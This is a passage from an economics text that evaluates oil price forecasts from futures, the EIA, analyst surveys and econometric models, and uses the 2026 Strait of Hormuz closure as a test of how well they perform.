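The figures are MSPE ratios against the no-change forecast for 1992 to mid-2014. The third column shows a gain of 19 to 36 percentage points, but those estimates use the whole sample, so the estimated premium for 2006 depends partly on prices from 2014. In the last column, which shows what a forecaster could have achieved at the time, the adjustment made futures-based forecasts much less accurate.

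Part of the problem was a shift in the premium around January 2005, which the full-sample model allows for but a forecaster could not have known about. Baumeister and Kilian then estimated the model only on data from 2005 onwards and tested it from 2009 to mid-2014. With a correction for timing, the model beat plain futures at three, six and nine months but not at twelve. This result is encouraging, but the test is short, and choosing to start the data in 2005 required hindsight. Reeve and Vigfusson's simpler real-time correction also failed. At twelve months, plain oil futures had an MSPE 38% lower than corrected futures.

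Another danger is that a model with many predictors can look accurate by chance. A regression with thirty predictors had a twelve-month ratio of 0.57, almost as good as the Hamilton–Wu model's. But Baumeister and Kilian found in simulations that thirty irrelevant variables could by chance lower the ratio by as much as 0.38.

The recovered expectation of the price a year ahead rose from about $30 in early 2003 to $100 in June 2008, while the futures curve was mostly flat or falling. The spot price in June 2008 was $134, so the market expected a substantial fall over the next year, though not the collapse that came within months.

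This doesn't settle whether traders were slow to learn. The method treats the most accurate forecast as the market's expectation, so it assumes that traders made no predictable mistakes. If they did, the estimated risk premium includes those mistakes. Baumeister and Kilian reply that nothing in the Hamilton–Wu model guarantees that it will explain the errors of 2003 to 2008. But they selected the model for its accuracy over a period that includes those years.

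Surveys can partly separate mistaken expectations from risk premiums, because analysts have no reason to include a risk premium in their survey answers. In Alquist and Kilian's test, twelve-month survey forecasts were too low by an average of $4.81, a larger error than that of futures prices. Analysts may not share traders' expectations, but this result suggests that mistaken expectations caused at least some of the errors in futures prices.

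### Why central banks use the curve

Alquist and colleagues report that the European Central Bank uses oil futures in its inflation forecasts and that the IMF uses them to predict the spot price. The Federal Reserve also uses futures in its policy discussions. In 2004 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, cited the six-year contract as a guide to the long-term price of supply. Such contracts were so thinly traded that, according to oil industry sources quoted by Alquist and Kilian, one trader with a couple of medium-term contracts could move the price by several dollars.

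Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, asked in June 2008 whether policymakers should keep using commodity futures after their poor recent record. In September 2026, Haag and colleagues still described central banks as using futures to judge what the market expects.

Baumeister and Kilian suggest several reasons why central banks use futures prices as forecasts. Futures prices are simple to use and immediately available, and have beaten other forecasts at some horizons. Central banks are also reluctant to depart from what they see as the collective wisdom of the market. A forecaster who follows the market is hard to blame, since nobody expects a central bank to beat it. This last reason is unrelated to accuracy and may explain why the practice continued through the years when futures prices were persistently too low.

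A bank could also use the futures price as its forecast only when it differs from the spot price by more than 5%, and use the spot price otherwise. Alquist and colleagues tested this rule. At horizons of up to a year, it reduced the MSPE by up to 6% compared with the no-change forecast, and the gains at three and six months were statistically significant. Beyond one year, it was much less accurate than the no-change forecast.

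## Judgemental forecasts by the US Energy Information Administration and by surveyed analysts

A bank that doesn't want to rely on the futures curve can use a judgemental forecast, which experts make after looking at models, data and the news. The best-known one for oil is in the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook*. The EIA has forecast quarterly oil prices since 1983 and has issued the outlook monthly since 1997, with forecasts up to two years ahead. Consensus Economics, a British company, surveys private analysts each month and publishes the average of their forecasts.

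### From barrels to a price

The EIA's outlook includes a balance of supply and demand, which determines how stocks will change:

stocks at the end of the month = stocks at the start + production − consumption

If consumption is 104 million barrels a day and production is 103 million, stocks fall by 30 million barrels in a 30-day month. The analysts then have to judge how this will affect the price.

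Some of the quantities depend on political assumptions. In its October 2026 outlook, the EIA assumed that the war would keep restricting oil exports from the Middle East until the end of the year, although convoys and alternative routes would gradually let more oil out. It estimated that producers in the region had shut in 4.8 million barrels a day of crude output in September, and forecast shut-ins of 4.5 million for the fourth quarter and 2.7 million for the first quarter of 2027. The EIA finalised the inputs on 1 October, so the forecast published on 6 October excludes any extra oil from a G7 announcement of 2 October.

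The forecast of an average Brent price of $105 in the fourth quarter therefore depends on those assumptions. Besides falling stocks, the outlook cites attacks on a Saudi pipeline and a severe shortage of diesel, which makes refiners want more crude. Baumeister and Kilian describe the EIA's price forecasts as traditionally "largely judgmental", which makes them hard for outsiders to replicate.

### An equation based on stocks

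One equation that the EIA has used is public. In *Forecasting Crude Oil Spot Price Using OECD Petroleum Inventory Levels*, Ye, Zyren and Shore (2002) wanted a model that was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet and used only one data series besides the price. They chose total OECD oil stocks, which include refined products and government reserves. In their tests, total stocks gave better forecasts than commercial stocks alone, which the Dées price rule uses. Production and demand added no significant information once the model included stocks.

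Stocks normally rise in summer and fall in winter, so the equation uses their deviation from a normal level:

normal stocks = constant + trend + seasonal adjustment for the month

If stocks have been above normal by the same amount for the past five months, the price equation simplifies to:

price = 3.45 + 0.809 × last month's price − 0.0159 × deviation − 0.0044 × change in stocks over the past year

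The price is for a barrel of WTI, and stocks are in millions of barrels. The full equation also has terms for recent changes in the deviation and uses different coefficients when stocks are below normal.

Suppose oil cost $20 last month, and stocks have been 50 million barrels above normal for half a year and are 60 million higher than a year ago. The equation gives a price for this month of 3.45 + 16.18 − 0.80 − 0.26, or about $18.60. If both stock figures stay the same, the price falls to $17.40 the following month and eventually approaches $12.50.

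The next table uses the full equation to show how the price changes if stocks move 100 million barrels away from normal in one month and stay there.

| Months after the move | Stocks above normal | Stocks below normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$0.32 | +$0.69 |
| 3 | −$5.44 | +$2.78 |
| 6 | −$6.43 | +$2.21 |
| 12 | −$8.99 | +$1.24 |
| 24 | −$8.35 | −$0.66 |

In the equation, a surplus has a much larger effect on the price than a shortage, and a shortage that lasts two years slightly lowers the price. The second result is implausible because the remaining barrels should become more valuable as stocks run down. The data, from January 1992 to February 2001, contain one very large surplus, in 1998, and one marked shortage soon afterwards, so the two sets of coefficients are estimated from few episodes. Ye and colleagues left open whether the relationship holds in very tight markets. This is a serious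 gap because the EIA used the equation to estimate the price effects of supply disruptions.

The equation fits well over the period used to estimate it. Starting from the actual price in December 1991 and using actual stocks after that, it followed the price for nine years with a typical error of $1.63. But a forecaster would have had to predict the stocks too.

The constant also ties the equation to the price level of the 1990s. When stocks are normal and no higher than a year earlier, the forecast price always returns to about $18. With WTI at $60, a level it passed in 2005, the original coefficients imply a price of $52 a month later. Ye and colleagues said users could update the model after a structural change, but updating corrects the forecasts only once the data include the new price level.

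### The EIA's record before 2026

The EIA did fairly well in the comparison by Alquist and colleagues, which covers forecasts from 1983 to 2009 of the price US refiners paid for imported crude. The ratio of mean squared prediction errors (MSPE) was 0.92 one quarter ahead and 0.97 four quarters ahead. Only the one-quarter improvement was statistically significant, at the 10% level.

These ratios depend on the choice of no-change forecast. Alquist and colleagues used the EIA's own estimate of the current quarter's average price. Like a monthly average, a quarterly average lags behind a rising or falling price. Baumeister and Kilian repeated the test for 1992 to 2012 using the latest monthly price instead.

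| Quarters ahead | MSPE ratio: March, June, September and December outlooks | MSPE ratio: outlooks one month later | Correct direction: March, June, September and December outlooks | Correct direction: outlooks one month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.12 | 46% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 48% | 57% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 58% | 63% |

The March forecasts are at a disadvantage because the EIA publishes its outlook early in the month, when its analysts can't yet know the average March price that the no-change forecast uses. The April forecasts have an advantage, because the analysts may know up to a month more than someone forecasting at the end of March. A fair score for the EIA probably lies between the scores for the two sets.

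With one more month of information, the EIA's forecasts are no longer at a disadvantage one quarter ahead. The ratio of 1.62 therefore reflects old price data more than bad judgement. But even the later outlooks were never significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast, and an end-of-month price would have been harder to beat than the monthly average used as the benchmark.

Baumeister and Kilian wanted the EIA to replace its judgemental forecasts with a combination of models like the one described earlier. When they added the EIA's forecast to their four-model combination, the MSPE ratio rose by about 0.05 at horizons of one and two quarters and hardly changed at four. This is evidence that the EIA's forecasts contained little useful information that the models lacked, at least in the end-of-quarter outlooks that Baumeister and Kilian used.

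The comparison favours the models in one respect. The EIA published its forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, whereas Baumeister and Kilian designed their combination afterwards and chose its four models using results from the same test period. They restricted the models to data available at the time of each forecast, but they already knew which models had worked.

The EIA's forecasts did slightly better in a newer test covering July 2005 to August 2022 (Kruse-Becher and Letixerant, 2024, *Oil price expectations in explosive phases*). Their MSPE ratios relative to a no-change forecast were 0.90 at three months, 1.03 at six, 0.96 at nine and 0.89 at twelve. The three-month gain was statistically significant and the twelve-month gain was borderline. But if the no-change forecast was a monthly average and the oil price followed a random walk, using the latest daily price instead would have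 reduced the MSPE by about 12% at three months, slightly more than the EIA's 10%.

### Private analysts and households

The Consensus Economics survey had about 70 participating firms when Alquist and colleagues studied it. They compared its average forecast for the WTI price with the no-change forecast from 1991 to 2009. The survey's mean squared prediction error was 1.52 times that of the no-change forecast at three months and 0.94 times at twelve, but the twelve-month gain was not statistically significant. The analysts predicted the direction of the price change correctly 45% of the time at three months and 54% at twelve.

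The twelve-month result also depends on the end of the sample. Up to December 2008, the survey was much less accurate than the no-change forecast at both horizons. The analysts then correctly expected prices to recover from the collapse, although they got the timing wrong. Futures prices also implied a recovery, so this success wasn't unique to expert judgement.

For most of the period, analysts expected oil to become cheaper. They also predicted a smoother path than the price followed, especially in 1990–91, 1999–2000 and 2003–2009. As with futures prices, this makes forecasts more accurate when a price increase fades but less accurate when it lasts, as it did before 2008.

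The EIA's specialists made errors similar to those of general economic forecasters, which suggests that the general forecasters didn't err simply because they knew too little about oil. According to Alquist and colleagues, the EIA's forecasts were generally too low from 2004 to mid-2008, too high after the collapse, and then too low again. Four-quarter forecasts made in successive quarters cover overlapping periods, so one surprise can cause several errors in the same direction, but it can't easily explain errors that persist for four years.

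American households did surprisingly well at forecasting petrol prices over five years. The University of Michigan's consumer survey asks them how much they expect prices to change, and Alquist and colleagues found that the median answer had an MSPE ratio of 0.77 and predicted the right direction 91% of the time. Households seem to take the current price and add general inflation. Applying the same rule to crude oil, using professional forecasts of inflation, gives a ratio of 0.86 at five years.

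This doesn't mean drivers understand the oil market better than analysts do. Over five years, inflation makes a rise in the dollar price quite likely, and a no-change forecast of that price leaves inflation out. Adding expected inflation didn't help at one year. Households also persistently underestimated the price of petrol between 1998 and 2004.

### Do forecasters use what they know?

If forecasters use all available information well, nothing known on the day of the forecast should predict their errors. Kruse-Becher and Letixerant tested a similar condition. For each month, they subtracted the squared error of the no-change forecast from the EIA's squared error, then tried to predict the difference from information available when the EIA made its forecast. This information included recent price shocks, the volatility traders expected, and an indicator of explosive price growth, or growth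 that feeds on itself.

These indicators could predict some of the difference in accuracy between the EIA's forecasts and the no-change forecast at every horizon. After the oil price had risen above its highest level of the previous three years, the EIA's forecasts at three, six and nine months tended to do worse relative to the no-change forecast. At nine and twelve months, they tended to do better when the explosive-growth indicator was high. That indicator reacts late, so it is high at the peak of a boom and the start of the crash. This pattern is plausibly because analysts expect a boom to end, which leads to large errors early on and good forecasts later.

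The table shows what happened when the two economists used these predictions to switch between the EIA's forecast and the no-change forecast.

| Months ahead | Share of the difference that was predictable | MSPE of switching ÷ MSPE of the EIA forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.97 |
| 6 | 23% | 0.92 |
| 9 | 13% | 0.96 |
| 12 | 9% | 1.03 |

Switching helped most at the six-month horizon, where it reduced the EIA's MSPE by 8.5%. But Kruse-Becher and Letixerant estimated the switching rule's coefficients from the whole period, including the outcomes, so a forecaster in 2007 could not have known them. The sample also contains only a few booms and crashes, mainly those of 2007–08, 2014, 2020 and 2022.

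Always choosing whichever of the EIA and no-change forecasts turned out to be more accurate would have reduced the EIA's MSPE by only 12% to 17%. Most of the EIA's error therefore came from price movements that the no-change forecast also missed.

Kruse-Becher and Letixerant also applied the test to market expectations and found the same weakness. They measured these expectations using futures prices adjusted for the risk premium with the Hamilton–Wu model, and could predict between 26% and 59% of the difference from the no-change forecast. So government analysts aren't the only ones who neglect information during booms, although some of the predictability may reflect errors in the estimated risk premium.

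### The World Bank's comparison

In its April 2024 commodity outlook, the World Bank (2024) compared five ways of forecasting the oil price one to eight quarters ahead, with a test period from the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2022:

- simple regressions, each using one predictor, such as US money growth or a survey of Chinese manufacturers
- a Bayesian VAR with commodity prices, production and world economic growth
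- Oxford Economics' Global Economic Model, a large macroeconometric model of 81 countries and several regional blocs
- a machine-learning model that splits past prices into components and forecasts each one
- the Consensus Economics survey

Up to a year ahead, the regressions, the survey and the machine-learning model had similar accuracy for oil. Beyond a year, the survey and the Oxford model were the two most accurate. The longer comparison excluded the regressions because they had no significant predictive power at those horizons.

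The next table gives the size of each approach's average error for oil, which cost $56.60 on average during the test.

| Approach | 3 to 12 months ahead | 15 to 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus survey | $1.60 | $1.50 |
| Oxford model | $2.20 | $1.00 |
| Machine learning | $3.20 | $2.40 |
| Simple regressions | $4.90 | |
| Bayesian VAR | $4.90 | $17.00 |

These averages measure bias, not accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Forecasts that are $30 too high one year and $30 too low the next have an average error of zero. The World Bank found no statistically significant differences in bias, although an error of $17 is large when oil is $57 a barrel.

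This comparison comes from *Forecasting Industrial Commodity Prices*, by Arroyo Marioli, Khadan and colleagues, which covered six approaches and also examined nickel, tin, zinc and other metals. Futures prices or simple regressions did well at short horizons, and consensus forecasts and the large macroeconometric model did well at long ones.

The Oxford model's success is encouraging evidence for large systems of equations such as the Dées model. The VARs and futures prices discussed earlier had usually forecast better than such systems, or at least had a longer record of tests.

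But the people who ran the model deserve part of the credit, because the World Bank notes that they had adapted it to the pandemic. The model's forecasts therefore don't show what the equations alone would have predicted. They were also available only twice a year, so there are about fifteen starting dates in seven years, and two-year forecasts from neighbouring dates overlap heavily.

The comparison also leaves out the no-change forecast. The survey could be among the best of the five methods and still be no more accurate than the latest price, as Alquist and colleagues found over three months in their earlier test. The World Bank's results help a forecaster choose between the five methods, but they don't show that any of them is worth using instead of the latest price.

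### What judgement can add

The pandemic provides the best evidence in these tests that judgement helps forecasts. All five approaches became less accurate, but the survey and the Oxford model performed better than the purely statistical methods. An analyst who read in March 2020 that governments were closing airports and offices could lower a forecast for oil demand the same day. A regression estimated on earlier years had no comparable event in its data and could not reflect the closures until new data arrived.

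Policy announcements give experts a similar advantage. If OPEC announces a production cut that will start in two months, a VAR that uses past output can take it into account only through its effect on the price until the cut appears in the data. An analyst can put it into the supply balance immediately. The October 2026 outlook, for example, included a loan of 40 million barrels from US emergency stocks that the government had announced two days before the EIA closed its inputs.

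This advantage is smaller when traders read the same news. The oil price may rise within minutes of an announcement, and the no-change forecast then includes the rise. The analyst can beat that forecast only by judging the size or duration of the effect better than the market does. The EIA's results at one quarter suggest that analysts rarely manage this, and that publishing a few weeks late can reduce accuracy by more than their judgement improves it.

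Judgemental forecasts are also hard to examine after they fail. Economists can run a VAR on data from 1995, change one variable and measure the effect, but they can't ask the EIA's analysts of 1995 to make their forecast again without the news about Iraq. When staff or methods change, nobody knows how much of the old record applies to the new forecasts.

Analysts may have personal reasons to keep their forecasts close to each other's. An analyst who predicts $80 along with everyone else won't stand out if oil rises to $120, but an analyst who alone predicts $120 could be embarrassed if oil doesn't reach it. The survey average can't reveal such herding, because it is the same whether analysts copy each other or reach the same view independently. Testing for herding would require the individual forecasts and the order in which analysts made them.

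The EIA publishes much of the supply balance behind its price forecast. If that forecast turns out to be wrong, an outsider can check whether the forecast of shut-in production was wrong too. With only a survey average, an outsider cannot tell whether the analysts misjudged the supply of oil or its effect on the price.

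## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 as a test

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and tankers almost stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Shipowners at first waited for insurers to adjust their contracts, and later feared attacks. Gulf producers soon ran out of storage and had to shut wells, starting with Iraq and Kuwait in early March. Oil flows through the strait averaged 4.9 million barrels a day in the second quarter, according to the EIA, down from 21.6 million in the last quarter of 2025.

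Brent reached $138 on 7 April, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EIA updates forecast amid continued Mideast disruption*. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the conflict and open the strait, and by 2 July Brent had fallen to $69, about its pre-war price. But attacks on ships resumed on 7 July, and Brent reached $105 on 23 July. In September attackers hit Saudi Arabia's East–West pipeline, which had been carrying more than 5 million barrels a day to the Red Sea, bypassing the strait. Brent climbed to $131 on 15 September. The pipeline partly reopened a week later, and Brent fell below $100 on 4 November.

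Brent averaged $81 in the first quarter and $103 in the second. The EIA's annual figures imply about $97 for the third. The fourth would average about $108 if November and December average the $100 that the EIA forecast on 10 November.

The next table compares monthly prices with shut-ins, the crude production that Gulf countries stopped because of the closure. The July price is an estimate from the quarterly figures.

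| Month in 2026 | Average Brent price | Shut-ins (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| March | $103 | 8.9 |
| April | $117 | 10.4 |
| May | $107 | 10.9 |
| June | $85 | 7.5 |
| July | about $85 | 5.5 |
| August | $91 | 5.8 |
| September | $114 | 4.8 |
| October | $124 | 2.5 |

Oil cost more in October than in May, although shut-ins had fallen by three-quarters. An equation that explains the price by the current loss of production would predict a much lower price in October. In June the price fell because traders saw the strait reopening. By October the world had been drawing down its stocks for months, attacks on tankers had spread to the Black Sea, and shipping rates had risen sharply.

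The price rule of Dées and colleagues includes stocks, which helps, but its use of capacity utilisation causes a problem in a blockade. Take the invented quarter used earlier, in which oil costs $25 and OPEC produces 27 million barrels a day from a capacity of 30 million. If a blockade removes 8 million barrels a day, utilisation drops from 90% to 63%, and the idle wells count as spare capacity. This lowers the price by $13, while the fall in output relative to quota raises it by only $8. Under the rule, the largest supply loss in history would therefore make oil about $5 cheaper before stocks change. To get a sensible result, the user has to know to reduce capacity by 8 million barrels a day as well, because oil that can't leave the Gulf can't cover a shortage. The price then rises by about $6 before stocks change.

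### Ten forecasts in ten months

In its last outlook before the war, the EIA predicted a large surplus of oil. It mentioned a conflict affecting Hormuz as a risk but assumed that Iranian production would stay stable. The table shows its forecasts from then on. The February figure for the fourth quarter comes from Commersant's *Brent spot prices dropped to 69 per barrel in 2025* (2026).

| Outlook published | Latest monthly average price | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for fourth quarter |
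|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | $67 | $58 | $54 |
| 10 March | $71 | $79 | |
| 7 April | $103 | $96 | $88 |
| 12 May | $117 | $95 | $89 |
| 9 June | $107 | $95 | $89 |
| 7 July | $85 | $82 | $70 |
| 11 August | about $85 | $87 | $78 |
| 9 September | $91 | $91 | $91 |
| 6 October | $114 | $96 | $105 |
| 10 November | $124 | $97 | about $108 |

In October, after the pipeline attacks, the EIA raised its fourth-quarter forecast by $14. In November it raised its forecast for 2026 from $96.32 to $97.44. This was the fourth increase in a row, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*.

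Most of the revisions followed changes in the assumed length of the closure. In EIA's *Hormuz closure and related production outages are key drivers* (2026), the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, explained that "to even run our model we have to make an assumption" about this. In March the EIA assumed a disruption of one month. In April it assumed that the conflict would be over by the end of April, and in May that the strait would reopen in late May, according to Rigzone's *EIA Sees Oil Deficit Widening in 2026*. In June it moved the reopening to the third quarter. In August it assumed severe constraints until the end of the month, and in October that exports would stay constrained for the rest of the year.

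Each of these assumptions was defensible when it was made, but nearly all of them had the closure ending too soon. When a forecaster assumes five or six times that a disruption is about to end, the direction of the next revision becomes fairly predictable. A forecast that gave some weight to a longer closure would have needed smaller revisions.

The April forecast looks best in hindsight. Its $96 for 2026 is within $2 of the November figure, even though it assumed the war would end in April. The next table shows how it came so close. The third-quarter forecast is the value implied by the annual average, and the last figure in the third column is partly a forecast.

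| Quarter of 2026 | April forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $81 | $81 | $0 |
| Second | $115 | $103 | +$12 |
| Third | about $100 | about $97 | +$3 |
| Fourth | $88 | about $108 | −$20 |

The second-quarter error is the most informative because the EIA underestimated the loss of supply and still overestimated the price. In April it forecast that shut-ins would average 6.9 million barrels a day for the quarter, but its July estimates for the same countries average 9.4 million. The EIA acknowledged in July that trade had been rerouted and demand had fallen faster than it had expected. If it had forecast shut-ins correctly but judged the market the same way, its price forecast would presumably have been even higher and further off.

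Whether the EIA beat the no-change forecast depends on which price the no-change forecast uses. March's average price of $103 was exactly right for the second quarter, and June's average of $85 was $12 too low for the third, while the EIA's July forecast of $74 was about $23 too low. But the latest daily prices did worse than the EIA both times, because Brent was almost $128 on 2 April and below $70 on 1 July, and neither price lasted. In most years the latest daily price is the better benchmark, so two quarters of wild swings are weak evidence about which to use in general.

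The 2026 figures also allow a rough check on the elasticity of demand. In February the EIA expected oil consumption to grow by 1.2 million barrels a day in 2026, but by November it expected a fall of 2.0 million. Consumption was therefore about 3% lower than forecast and the price was 68% higher, which implies an elasticity of about −0.04, close to the −0.05 that Smith had suggested. The true response to price may be weaker still, because government limits on fuel use and airlines' flight cuts in the Middle East also reduced consumption. Changes in stocks made up for slightly more of the lost supply than lower consumption did. The EIA had expected 3.1 million barrels a day to go into storage, but about 0.7 million came out.

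Private forecasts could differ widely from the EIA's. On 4 November the Dutch bank Rabobank projected that Brent would average $120 a barrel in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Rabobank Sees Brent Averaging $120 in First Half of 2027*, 2026). Six days later the EIA forecast less than $90 for the second quarter of that year. Even the direction of oil stocks depended on whether crude at sea was counted. In October world stocks rose because more crude was at sea, while stocks on land kept falling.

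### The Dallas Fed's model of rare disasters

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas instead published several price paths, one for each length of closure. Its quarterly model is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives prices from the decisions of households and companies that plan ahead. In the model, companies need both oil and capital and can't easily replace one with the other. A storage firm buys oil when it expects the price to rise. The price balances supply and demand, so the model has no price rule or OPEC quota.

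Kilian, Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the 2026 Iran War on U.S. Inflation*, set out how disasters enter the model. In simplified form:

log of oil output = normal level − 0.2 × disaster

The disaster variable equals one during a major geopolitical disruption and zero otherwise, and a disruption removes about 20% of world output. Each disruption has a 67% probability of continuing into the next quarter. Its expected length is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − 0.67), or about 3 quarters, which matches the length of the disruption that followed the 1973 Arab–Israeli war.

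The probability that a new disaster begins changes over time. Suppose it is normally 1% a quarter. A typical shock in the model multiplies it by about four, to 4.1%. Half of the remaining increase, measured in logs, fades each quarter, so the probability falls to 2.0% after one quarter and 1.4% after two. Such a shock raises the oil price even if no disaster follows, because the storage firm buys oil in case one does. When a disaster happens, the firm sells from its stocks, which reduces the first quarter's price rise but leaves less oil to sell in the second.

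Kilian, Plante and Richter, in *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means for the global economy*, had already used the model in March. They assumed the strait would close for the whole second quarter and the world would lose close to 20% of its oil supply. The disruptions of 1973 and 1990 removed a little over 6%. The table shows their projected WTI prices, starting from $60 before the war.

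| Quarter of 2026 | Closed for one quarter | Closed for two quarters | Closed for three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $98 | $98 | $98 |
| Third | $68 | $115 | $115 |
| Fourth | $67 | $76 | $132 |

Comparing these with outcomes requires WTI prices. The EIA's November forecast for WTI in 2026 was $88.29, according to 每日经济新闻's *EIA：2026年WTI均价预计88.29美元/桶 此前预测88.21美元/桶* (2026), about $9 below its forecast for Brent. Subtracting $9 from the quarterly Brent prices gives WTI prices of roughly $94 for the second quarter, $88 for the third and $99 for the fourth.

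The $98 forecast for the second quarter was close to the actual price, but it assumed that the world would lose 20% of its oil, which was too high. Shut-ins averaged 9.6 million barrels a day that quarter, about 9% of world production. Measured instead by the fall in shipments through Hormuz, less the extra oil that went through the Red Sea, the loss was about 13%. In the model, a 20% loss raised the price by 63%, while the actual loss of 9% to 13% raised it by about 57%. Each lost barrel therefore raised the price some 40% to 100% more than in the model, but the overstated loss offset this error in the forecast.

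No column matches the rest of the year, because the strait was neither open nor fully closed. The third-quarter price was between the scenarios' $68 and $115. The March article puts the probability of the strait remaining closed at 58% in the third quarter and 35% in the fourth. Weighting the scenario prices by these probabilities gives forecasts of about $95 and $92, both within $8 of the rough outcomes. This is better than any single column, though the probabilities came from an assumption about 1973 and the assumed loss was again too large.

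Kilian and co-authors never made such a forecast. "We do not forecast the evolution of the price of oil," they wrote in April. In their March article, they did not project how long the closure would last, and they warned that trouble in the tanker market or rising insurance rates could push the price above the model's path. Tanker rates did rise sharply in October.

Their later versions show how much the assumptions matter. The April paper kept the 20% loss but raised the price path to $103, $132 and $167 for a three-quarter closure. It also raised the probability of a continued closure from 58% to 67%, which may explain the higher prices. Kilian, Plante and colleagues, in *Implications of the Iran war for U.S. inflation*, then reduced the loss to 15% to allow for oil that producers had diverted to other ports.

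| Length of closure | March: 20% loss | April: 20% loss | Later: 15% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $98 | $103 | $94 |
| Two quarters | $115 | $132 | $104 |
| Three quarters | $132 | $167 | $115 |

The table shows peak WTI prices, as quarterly averages in the first two columns and monthly averages in the last. For the same three-quarter closure, the peaks range from $115 to $167.

The 15% version comes closest to what happened in the second quarter. In its main scenario, the strait reopens after one quarter, but nobody knows when supplies will return to normal, and WTI stays above $80 for the rest of 2026. That misses the slump around the end of June, when even Brent fell below $70. In the scenario with a three-quarter closure, WTI peaks at $115 in October. Subtracting $9 from October's Brent price gives the same figure, but the scenario's main assumption had failed by then, since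 shut-ins were just over 2% of world production.

### Regression trees and an imposed path for stocks

Baumeister, Clark and Huber, whose worst-case scenario came up at the start, used a model that can respond differently when stocks are low. It has seven monthly variables, including the real Brent price, fuel consumption, OECD stocks and refining margins, and twelve months of history:

this month's values = linear part + flexible part + shocks

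The linear part is an ordinary VAR. The flexible part is a sum of 250 regression trees, a machine-learning method. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about past data, and its prediction is the average outcome among the months with the same answers. A hypothetical tree might add nothing to the price forecast if stocks were not below normal, 4% if stocks were below normal and the world economy was strong, and 1% if stocks were below normal and the economy was not strong. A linear VAR has constant effects, so low stocks would change its forecast by the same amount whether or not the economy was strong.

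A single tree forecasts poorly, so the method adds up many small trees and limits how much each one contributes. The typical size of the shocks also changes over time.

Baumeister and colleagues prescribed a path for OECD stocks in the scenario. Stocks fall in a straight line for four months from the end of February, to the record low of February 1977. They stay there for a year and then recover half of the loss over six months. The simulation runs one month at a time, replacing the model's figure for stocks with the prescribed one and letting the other variables react in later months. Repeating this with different shocks gives a range of prices.

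| Date | Median Brent price in the scenario | Outcome or EIA forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2026 | just below $100 | $103, $117, $107, $85 |
| October 2026 | $140 | $125 |
| End of 2026 | nearly $150 | about $100 (forecast) |
| Mid-2027 | $166 | below $90 (forecast) |

The scenario prices are in March 2026 dollars, which makes little difference over these months. After the summer, the scenario and actual prices were closest in October. The scenario price rises steadily until then, whereas the actual price collapsed, recovered and had fallen below $100 again by early November. The scenario matched the rise in refining margins better. Its margins increase by more than $40 a barrel between June and October, which Baumeister and colleagues found in line with actual gasoline and diesel margins.

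Oil stocks probably didn't follow the projected path. The EIA estimates that world stocks fell by another 1.2 million barrels a day in the third quarter, which would hardly have been possible if they had reached their working minimum in June. The $140 price is based on a more severe shortage than the one that occurred, so one would expect it to be too high, which is consistent with the $15 gap.

The imposed floor also leaves the model with little comparable data. Trees can only average outcomes that have already occurred, and stocks had been this low only in the 1970s, when the world used much less oil and the same number of barrels lasted longer. The model also includes the fall in stocks but not its cause, so a drawdown after a blockade has the same effect in the model as one after a boom in demand.

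Baumeister and colleagues describe the exercise as using only information from February 2026. That is true of the equations and of nearly all the data, except the March oil price on the day of the emergency stock release. But the scenario also relies on later information. It includes the release itself, which came after February, and Baumeister and colleagues justify parts of the stock path with reports from June and August.

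If stocks follow the imposed path, the estimated probability of Brent exceeding $200 a barrel rises from 8% to 28% during 2027. If that path had a 10% chance of occurring, it would contribute less than 3 percentage points to the overall probability of oil above $200.

A separate test covers ordinary forecasts, with no imposed path, from January 2020 to February 2026. It scores the 5% and 95% quantiles relative to the no-change forecast, so a score below one means the model's forecast did better than the no-change forecast.

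| Quantile and model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%: VAR with trees | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 5%: linear VAR | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 5%: random walk | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 95%: VAR with trees | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 95%: linear VAR | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 95%: random walk | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

All three models let the size of shocks vary over time. The trees make a large difference only for the upper tail one month ahead, where a random walk with changing volatility achieves most of the gain. At six and twelve months, the linear VAR is nearly as good as the VAR with trees. The twelve-month gains over the no-change forecast are statistically significant for both VARs in both tails, but the one-month gains are not. The test therefore supports using economic variables and changing volatility to judge risks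 a year ahead, but offers little support for the trees. Because it ends in the month the war began, it can't show how the models perform when oil stocks run out.

Baumeister and colleagues criticise the Dallas Fed's inflation study for combining a single oil price path with a linear VAR, which leaves out uncertainty and non-linear effects. The criticism fits the second step, from oil prices to inflation, better than it fits the oil model, where risk and non-linear responses are central. The oil model also includes an explicit cause for the shortage, unlike the VAR with trees.

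### Spot at $124, futures at $92

Brent's spot price averaged $124 in October, and Brent futures traded near $92 in mid-November. Most of that $32 difference comes from comparing different dates, rather than from traders expecting prices to fall. The spot price had already dropped below $100 by 4 November, as more oil left through the strait using ship-to-ship transfers off Oman. That drop accounts for at least $24 of the difference.

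The remaining $8 or so reflects both any further fall in the spot price and the slope of the futures curve, which scarce stocks would have tilted downwards. Traders may also have expected prices to fall, as the EIA did when it forecast $77 for the last quarter of 2027. A risk premium could explain some of the gap too, and a single futures price isn't enough to separate these causes.

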